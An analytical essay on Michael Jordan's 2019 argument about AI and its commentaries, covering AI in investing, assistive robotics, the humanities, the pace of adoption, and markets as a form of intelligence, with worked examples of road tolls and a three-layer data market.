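Six years later, Lo expected much more of AI. In InvestmentNews' *MIT's Andrew Lo sees AI ready to run your money* (2025), he predicts that within five years large language models will be technically capable of making real investment decisions for clients. They might even meet the fiduciary standard, the duty to act in the client's best interest. The article opens with an anecdote in which ChatGPT advised him to sell his shares in the vaccine maker Moderna, he kept them, and the price plunged. One correct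 recommendation is very weak evidence, since a coin flip would have given the same advice half the time.

The software Lo proposed in 2019 was meant to protect clients from their own errors. An agent that trades for them takes the decision away, so Jordan's term "augmentation" no longer fits it well. Lo still favours collaboration, with people supplying intuition and relationships and machines supplying speed and memory. He also thinks a good adviser must understand clients emotionally and socially, which keeps the human model from 2019 but gives it a new use.

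Lo's forecast runs to mid-2030 and covers only technical capability, and it is plausible given how fast models have improved since. He says separately that finance needs extra layers of protection before such tools become useful, and that Wall Street is right to be careful. His cautionary example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The firm's system had sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Better software would have helped, but so would assigning someone to read the emails, so Lo's example is close to Grosz's concern.

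### Welling and the companies

Welling, who worked partly in industry, stressed the role of companies. Jordan agreed that their involvement was essential and "even revolutionary". But he objected to companies, and said he had a particular one in mind, that kept promising AI would solve a problem it was not remotely ready to solve. He called this a feint that let a company avoid rethinking its business model, which might rest on an easy but unhealthy way of using the internet.

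He didn't name it, though Facebook fits the description. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Congress in April 2018 that AI tools would be able to handle the nuances of hate speech in five to ten years.

Jordan's complaint combines an objection about AI's readiness with one about business models. Readiness is an empirical question for each task, and that objection has weakened because AI is now ready for many tasks that it could not do in 2019. The objection about business models doesn't depend on AI's capability. A better classifier removes more of the posts that break a platform's rules, but the platform still earns money by holding people's attention, so it still has a reason to show them whatever keeps them scrolling.

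Industry's importance also puts everyone outside it at a disadvantage. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* that limited access to computing power allows corporations to capture the field, and they ask whether research led by scholars or communities is still possible. This is a problem for Jordan's plan, in which universities bring the disciplines together. Universities can still examine what companies announce, however. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (May 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues use one such announcement to argue for independent evaluation.

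### What the systems are for

Matarić works on socially assistive robotics, building robots that give people social rather than physical help, for example by encouraging a stroke patient to exercise. Jordan had long admired this work. He took from her commentary a warning to be careful in setting the overall goal of any system that deals with people, because health depends on "physical activity, social connectedness, and a sense of purpose". Armitage (2019), in *Countdown to Big Data in Precision Health*, gives the everyday example of people going for a jog because a friend invites them.

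Matarić says in Communications of the ACM's *Personalizing Interactions* that engineers often pick the wrong problem. They assume that patients forget their medicine or don't know how to do their exercises. In her experience, the harder problem is that the medicine and exercises remind patients that they are ill, and that the exercises are boring and can carry a stigma. Suppose a designer therefore tells a robot to maximize a patient's weekly minutes of exercise. The robot may succeed by replacing her walks with her daughter, and she would lose some of the company that her health also depends on.

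Matarić has a similar fear about her own field, that others will tell vulnerable people to rely on their agent and leave them more isolated. She wants agents to connect people with one another. Her evidence that such robots help includes a study in college dormitories, where some students received therapy from a chatbot and others from a robot running the same language model. Psychiatric distress fell measurably only among the students with the robot. Using the same model for both was good design because it left the robot's physical body as the main difference. But a measurable fall in one group and not the other is weaker evidence than a measured difference between the groups. The result also doesn't show whether the students saw more of their friends.

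Crane, the classicist, wrote that for the humanist "intelligence augmentation must now and forever be our goal", and that machine learning matters only if it makes us more intelligent and deepens our understanding. Jordan found the association with the humanities thought-provoking but did not develop it. Crane's test is stricter than Jordan's. A translation program that lets a student get through Homer without any Greek augments intelligence in Jordan's sense, but it meets Crane's test only if the student understands Homer better afterwards. Crane's own Perseus Digital Library supports that kind of understanding by letting readers click on a Greek word to see its grammatical form and look it up in a dictionary.

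Klein and colleagues use Crane's phrase to explain that their disciplines seldom produce a simple conclusion and more often produce a better grasp of a large question. They also extend Jordan's idea of provenance, which covers where data came from and whether they still apply. Historians also ask what is missing from the archive because nobody digitized or transcribed it, or because the people concerned had no chance to leave a record. A hospital could use that question, given Jordan's remark that large systems have a lot of data on a few people and very little on most.

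The humanities have not yet gained the place that Jordan offered them. Klein and colleagues looked at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, where one might expect to find humanities research. A retrospective classed 11% of its papers as philosophy, and no other humanities discipline was prominent enough for its own category. Klein and colleagues suspect that philosophy is more common because it can abstract away from the messiness of real people, which suits mathematical work. If they are right, computer scientists have been drawing on the part of the humanities least like what Grosz and Matarić ask for.

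Willett, writing as an engineer, defined engineering as the integration of scientific and mathematical disciplines to produce "useful technology for human benefit". Jordan praised this definition for including humans, but it leaves open who decides what counts as a benefit, a question Matarić raises.

Willett's technical work bears directly on Jordan's main example. In imaging, a scanner records measurements *y* = *A*(*x*) + noise, where *x* is the thing inside the body and *A* is the physics of the machine. Neural networks can learn to recover *x* from *y*. In a 2026 talk for IEEE ICIP, a conference on image processing, Willett shows how older algorithms can guide the design of such networks. Her list of open problems includes measuring the networks' uncertainty and keeping them reliable under "distribution shift", when the data in use differ from the data in training. Replacing a clinic's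 scanner can cause such a shift because it changes *A*. The failure that Jordan encountered in an examination room is therefore also an unsolved problem in mathematics, and progress on it would help regardless of what institutions do.

### Who sets the pace

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, later lent support to the institutional side of the exchange. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with earlier transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and argue that the speed at which people and organizations change limits how fast such a technology takes effect. They consider benchmarks a poor guide to that speed because benchmarks measure what is easy to score and miss much of what a job involves. They want policy to aim mainly at resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. In November 2026, they and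 Rishi Bommasani repeated the argument about pace in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while expecting AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Conversable Economist suggested in 2019 that economists study AI's effect on jobs task by task, and a project can be studied the same way. Suppose a hospital needs 36 months to introduce a diagnostic system, 6 to build the software and 30 for trials, contracts and training. If AI makes building the software ten times faster, the total falls to 30.6 months, a saving of 15%. Similarly, the economist Paul David found that factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and routines, some four decades after the first power stations opened.

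This argument supports Grosz most. If people and organizations are the slow part, then the benefits of a design that ignores them will take longest to arrive, and the years that she says the disciplines need to learn to work together become a real constraint. The argument also supports Lo's distinction between what a model can do and what clients and regulators will trust it to do. The point about benchmarks supports Matarić, since no program can check a sense of purpose the way it checks a proof. Welling's emphasis on industry fits the argument less well, because the companies that speed up capability don't control how fast a hospital changes. Crane and Willett were writing about what the technology should be for, which an argument about pace doesn't settle.

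The argument is weaker if AI also shortens the other 30 months, for instance by drafting the contracts and training the staff. A start-up that runs mostly on AI agents could also avoid much of the delay because it has no old departments to reorganize, and it can take customers from firms that do. That already looks feasible in software. In medicine, the start-up would still need regulators to approve its product, hospitals to buy it, and patients to agree to the treatment.

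## Jordan's case for markets as a second kind of intelligence

Jordan's answer to McCord, the longest argument in the rejoinder, is that AI researchers could learn from markets as well as from the brain.

### What the Martians see

Jordan imagines a young computer industry on Mars whose engineers look to Earth for something intelligent to copy. They consider brains but soon get discouraged. Each neuron is a complicated cell, branching fibres connect about a hundred billion of them, and the engineers cannot tell from this network how a person reasons or forms an abstraction. Human brains also evolved to do some things well and others badly, and may not suit Martian problems.

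Then the Martians notice that almost every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish it offers, day after day. Nobody plans this for the whole city. A cook orders tomatoes when they run low, a wholesaler raises prices when stocks are thin, and each knows only a small part of what is going on. Jordan calls the system intelligent "by any reasonable definition", because it adapts, works at small and large scale, and has lasted for thousands of years. Its principles are less mysterious than the brain's.

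Jordan wants microeconomics, the study of how people and firms make choices and how those choices combine, to be a "first-class citizen" beside computer science and statistics.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who also won the Nobel prize in economics, had made a different point with a visitor from Mars, whose telescope shows firms as solid green areas and market transactions as red lines between them (quoted in Conversable Economist's *some ruminations from mars on organizations and informal jobs*, 2020). Simon's *Organizations and Markets* (1991) concluded that modern economies are better called "organizational economies" than market economies. The restaurant's tomatoes probably pass through a large wholesaler, where managers direct the staff. So some of what Jordan's Martians admire is planning, though on a much smaller scale than a whole city.

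Another objection is that markets depend on human minds. A buyer at a fish market smells the fish, guesses how busy the weekend will be, and remembers who cheated him last year. Without such people the supply would stop, so a market may just be human intelligence in another form. Jordan replies that many market decisions "do not require very much of the human", and that engineers could mimic the simple decisions and concentrate on the overall system.

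Experiments give him some support. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a simulated auction with programs that bid at random but could not trade at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the available gains from trade, so the efficiency came mostly from the auction's rules. But they traded a single good whose costs and values the experimenters had fixed, so they didn't have to decide what to grow or invent the refrigerated truck. A market is therefore a good model for coordinating decisions, but it is a poor model for having ideas, which is closer to what McCord meant by intelligence.

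### The road to the airport

Jordan's practical argument starts with recommendation systems. If two customers of a website have bought many of the same books, the site recommends to each what the other bought. This works well for books because the publisher can print more copies. It fails when the thing recommended is scarce. An app that recommends a route to the airport is harmless while few people use it, but once many do, it sends them all down the same road and creates a jam.

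Jordan gives no numbers, but an example shows what he means. Suppose 100 drivers can take either a highway, where the trip takes 20 + 0.5*x* minutes with *x* cars on it, or a side road, where it always takes 50 minutes.

| How drivers are divided | Cars on highway | Highway trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app sends everyone to the highway | 100 | 70 min | 70 min |
| Each driver picks the faster road | 60 | 50 min | 50 min |
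| Best split | 30 | 35 min | 45.5 min |

Free choice beats the app, but it still puts twice too many cars on the highway. Drivers keep joining until the highway is no faster than the side road, and they ignore the half-minute that each of them adds to everyone else's trip. The drivers' total time is

*x*(20 + 0.5*x*) + 50(100 − *x*),

which is smallest at *x* = 30.

An app could reach the best split by picking 30 drivers at random to take the highway. Jordan objects to assigning people "willy-nilly", because some are in a hurry and others aren't. Suppose 30 of the drivers value a minute at $1 and the other 70 value it at $0.20. With 30 drivers on it, the highway saves each of them 15 minutes, worth $15 to a hurried driver and $3 to an unhurried one. A random 30 would include about 9 hurried drivers, so the time saved would be worth about 9 × $15 + 21 × $3 = $198. With a $5 toll, only the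 30 hurried drivers take the highway. The average trip is still 45.5 minutes, but the time saved is worth $450.

The toll leaves nobody worse off than free choice does. The hurried drivers each gain $10 after paying the toll, and the others still take 50 minutes. If the operator splits the $150 it collects equally among all the drivers, each also gets $1.50.

The operator can find a suitable toll without knowing anything about individual drivers, because any toll between $3 and $15 gives this result. At $2, ten unhurried drivers would also take the highway, and the operator would see 40 cars and raise the price. Jordan goes further and proposes a two-way market, in which street segments bid for drivers and drivers decide on the spot what a faster trip is worth. The price of an empty road could then drop to attract drivers.

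### Can a platform learn what people want?

Jordan thinks large technology companies go wrong at this point. They are used to advertising, where computers use as much data as possible to work out what users want. He calls this "absurd" for most real-world decisions, because what people want depends on small details and changes from moment to moment. He also thinks people would not want a company to come that close to their private thoughts. In 2026 he told Machine Learning Street Talk that no amount of data can show whether someone walking down a street in Copenhagen will buy a particular product.

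Asking drivers whether they are in a hurry doesn't work either. If the highway is free to anyone who says yes, everyone has a reason to say yes. With a toll, drivers have to pay to make that claim.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in 1945, saying that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI changes this because it can turn the local knowledge people used to carry in their heads into a usable form and process far more of it. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with these predictions. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that AI could centralize power in this way.

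Jordan was too confident when he wrote that there is "no way" for companies to collect enough data, because an AI assistant that can read a driver's calendar and boarding pass could make a good guess at how late the driver is. His point about privacy has held up better, and the airport example shows how much drivers could lose. A platform that knew how each driver valued time could charge every hurried driver just under $15. It would collect nearly $450 instead of $150, and the drivers would keep almost none of the gain. They would do better in a market where an AI assistant bids for them and keeps their information private.

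### Wealth, neighbours and gravity

The economist Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, quoted the argument at length in the month the journal launched because he couldn't see how to summarize it without "doing violence to it". He could think of "all sorts of issues and concerns" but thought it had "an interesting force and plausibility". He didn't list his concerns, but the airport example raises at least two.

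One is that willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as hurry. If *u* is the harm that a minute's delay does to a driver, and *λ* is the harm of giving up a dollar, the driver will pay up to

*v* = *u*/*λ*

dollars to save a minute. A cleaner about to miss a flight to a funeral might have *u* = 10 and *λ* = 50, so she would pay $0.20. A banker with an hour to spare might have *u* = 2 and *λ* = 2, and would pay $1. The toll puts the banker on the highway, although a minute matters five times as much to the cleaner.

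Jordan does not discuss this problem in the rejoinder, but he says that drivers would pay "in some currency", which need not be money. A city could give every driver 100 travel credits a month. Spending credits today would leave fewer for later, so drivers would save them for days when they were really in a hurry. The city would have to ban the sale of credits so that wealthy drivers could not buy more, but the ban would hurt a poor driver who would rather have the cash.

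Credits would also come closer to Jordan's idea of fairness. In his reply to Candès and colleagues, who had discussed equality of opportunity, he suggests asking that a system "assays and respects everyone's utilities". Respecting the cleaner's utility requires attention to *u*, but a toll in dollars measures *v*.

The toll could also harm the people who live along the side road, because it puts 30 more cars there than free choice would. If 300 households live there and each car causes each of them 5 cents' worth of noise and fumes, the damage is $15 a car, or $450 in all, which cancels the drivers' whole gain. If the damage were 6 cents instead of 5, the toll would do more harm than good, even though no driver would have reason to complain. Economists usually recommend charging drivers for the damage, but someone outside the market has to measure it and set the charge.

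Jordan accepts that markets need regulation and that finding the right rules takes time. He compares building large information systems without considering markets to doing civil engineering "while ignoring gravity". He says gravity also sometimes brings down people and bridges, so engineers learn to respect and tame it. The comparison supports studying markets, since drivers will respond to prices and traffic whether or not an engineer has planned for it. It gives less reason to expect that regulation will tame markets, because firms look for ways around a new rule and lobby to change it, while gravity stays the same whatever the building code.

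### Meals and music

Like the route app, restaurant apps can send too many people to one place. Jordan's remedy is again a two-way market, in which diners and restaurants see each other through recommendation systems. A restaurant with twenty empty tables could find people nearby who like its kind of food and can afford it, then offer them a discount. Machine learning would narrow tens of thousands of restaurants to a few good matches, and the diners and restaurants would decide the rest.

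He also wrote in 2019 that few of us have any direct connection to the people who make our music and clothes or write what we read. He expected markets that made such connections to create jobs. Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, gives a working example, the music company UnitedMasters. He advised the company on its market design and sits on its board. Besides artists and listeners, its market includes a third group, brands that need songs for their products and publicity. A machine learning model finds a suitable song for a brand, and the artist gets paid at that moment. Other brands can see how the audience reacts and approach the artist themselves.

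UnitedMasters has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, and Jordan calls it a case of AI creating jobs, but the number signed doesn't show how many earn a living. Musicians, listeners and brands each want to be where the others are, so the largest market tends to keep growing. Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that some of these services become monopolies quickly, and said he leaves it to his economist friends to decide whether they need regulation.

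### From the Martians to the 2025 paper

In 2019 Jordan presented the market as an alternative to the brain. *How AI Fails Us*, which he later wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, describes intelligence itself as "social and relational" rather than autonomous. In the 2025 paper he applies this idea to large language models. Anyone who uses one deals indirectly with the vast number of people whose writing went into it, so he thinks comparing the model to a culture makes as much sense as comparing it to a person. He also sees an economic problem. Search engines used people's pages for free but sent visitors in return. A chatbot gives the answer itself, so the visitors stop coming and the writers get little for their work.

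Jordan also gives a new animal example, a maze with twice as much food on the left as on the right. A lone mouse does best by always going left, but real mice go left only about two-thirds of the time. That split makes sense for a group. If 90 mice share 60 pieces of food on the left and 30 on the right, they leave 30 pieces uneaten if they all go left, while a two-to-one split gives each mouse one piece. Jordan takes this explanation from a 2011 paper by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo, who also wrote one of the commentaries. The mice manage without a toll because dividing a fixed amount of food this way wastes none of it, whereas every extra car on a highway delays other drivers.

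Much of the paper is about getting people to reveal what they know, as the toll does. Jordan gave Machine Learning Street Talk the example of drug approval. If a regulator wrongly approves 5% of useless drugs and an approved drug earns $1 billion, submitting a useless drug is worth $50 million on average, so a company will do it whenever the trial costs less than that. Jordan and three colleagues looked for terms under which a company that knows its drug is useless can't expect to profit. They proved that the terms work exactly when the payoffs are "e-values", quantities calculated from the trial data that average no more than 1 if the drug has no effect. A company that stakes a dollar on a useless drug therefore gets back at most a dollar on average.

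### The three-layer data market

The paper also describes a market for personal data, which Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *On Three-Layer Data Markets*, had worked out mathematically. A user gets a service from one or more platforms, such as payment companies. The platforms sell what they learn about the user to a data buyer, such as an advertiser, after adding random noise to protect the user's privacy. Events happen in this order:

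1. Each platform decides whether to operate and how much noise to add.
2. The user decides which platforms to join.
3. The platforms set their prices.
4. The buyer decides whose data to buy.

In the simplest case, the user's data is a single number from a bell curve with variance 1. A platform sees it with an error that also has variance 1, which halves its uncertainty, so the model values the service at ½ for both the user and the platform. If the platforms add noise of variance *σ*² before selling, the buyer's uncertainty falls by

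*I* = 1/(2 + *σ*²) with one seller, or *I* = 2/(3 + *σ*²) with two.

The payoffs are:

- User: ½ for each platform joined, minus *α* × *I*
- Platform: ½ + the price of the data − the cost of the service
- Buyer: *β* × *I* − the prices paid

Here *α* is how much the user minds losing privacy and *β* is how much the buyer values the information. For illustration, let *α* = 4 and *β* = 1.

A single platform adds as little noise as the user will accept. With *σ*² = 6, the buyer learns 1/8, and the user's privacy loss of 4 × 1/8 = 1/2 equals the value of the service. With two platforms, each lowers its noise to 5. The buyer then learns 1/4, and the user's loss of 1 equals the combined value of both services, so the user is no better off than without any platform.

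The buyer does gain from the competition. Each platform can charge only for what its data adds to the other's, which is 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.107. The buyer therefore pays about 0.214 in total for information worth 0.25. Fallah and colleagues prove that the user still ends up with zero when there are more platforms, if the user cares enough about privacy and the buyer's valuation is either high enough or low enough.

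In the model, platforms protect privacy only just enough to stop the user from leaving. This is awkward for Jordan's case, since he says in the 2025 paper that users will shop around for privacy, which gives platforms a reason to protect it.

Regulation can help the user, though a complete ban on selling data isn't always best. Suppose one platform costs 0.4 to run and the other costs 0.55, so that the second can't survive without selling data. With the same *α* and *β*, the outcomes are:

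| Rule | Platforms operating | User's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Both | 0 |
| Neither platform may sell data | Cheaper one only | 0.50 |
| Both must add noise of at least 15 | Both | 0.56 |
| The cheaper one may not sell; the other must add noise of at least 15 | Both | 0.76 |

A ban protects privacy but puts the more expensive platform out of business. The last rule keeps both services and exposes the user to only one seller. If both platforms could cover their costs without selling data, a ban would be best and the user would gain 1.

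The model assumes that the platforms know *α*, or exactly how much the user minds losing privacy. Jordan said platforms couldn't find out this sort of thing when he discussed the road to the airport. If they had to guess, they might add more noise than some users insist on, and those users would benefit even without regulation.
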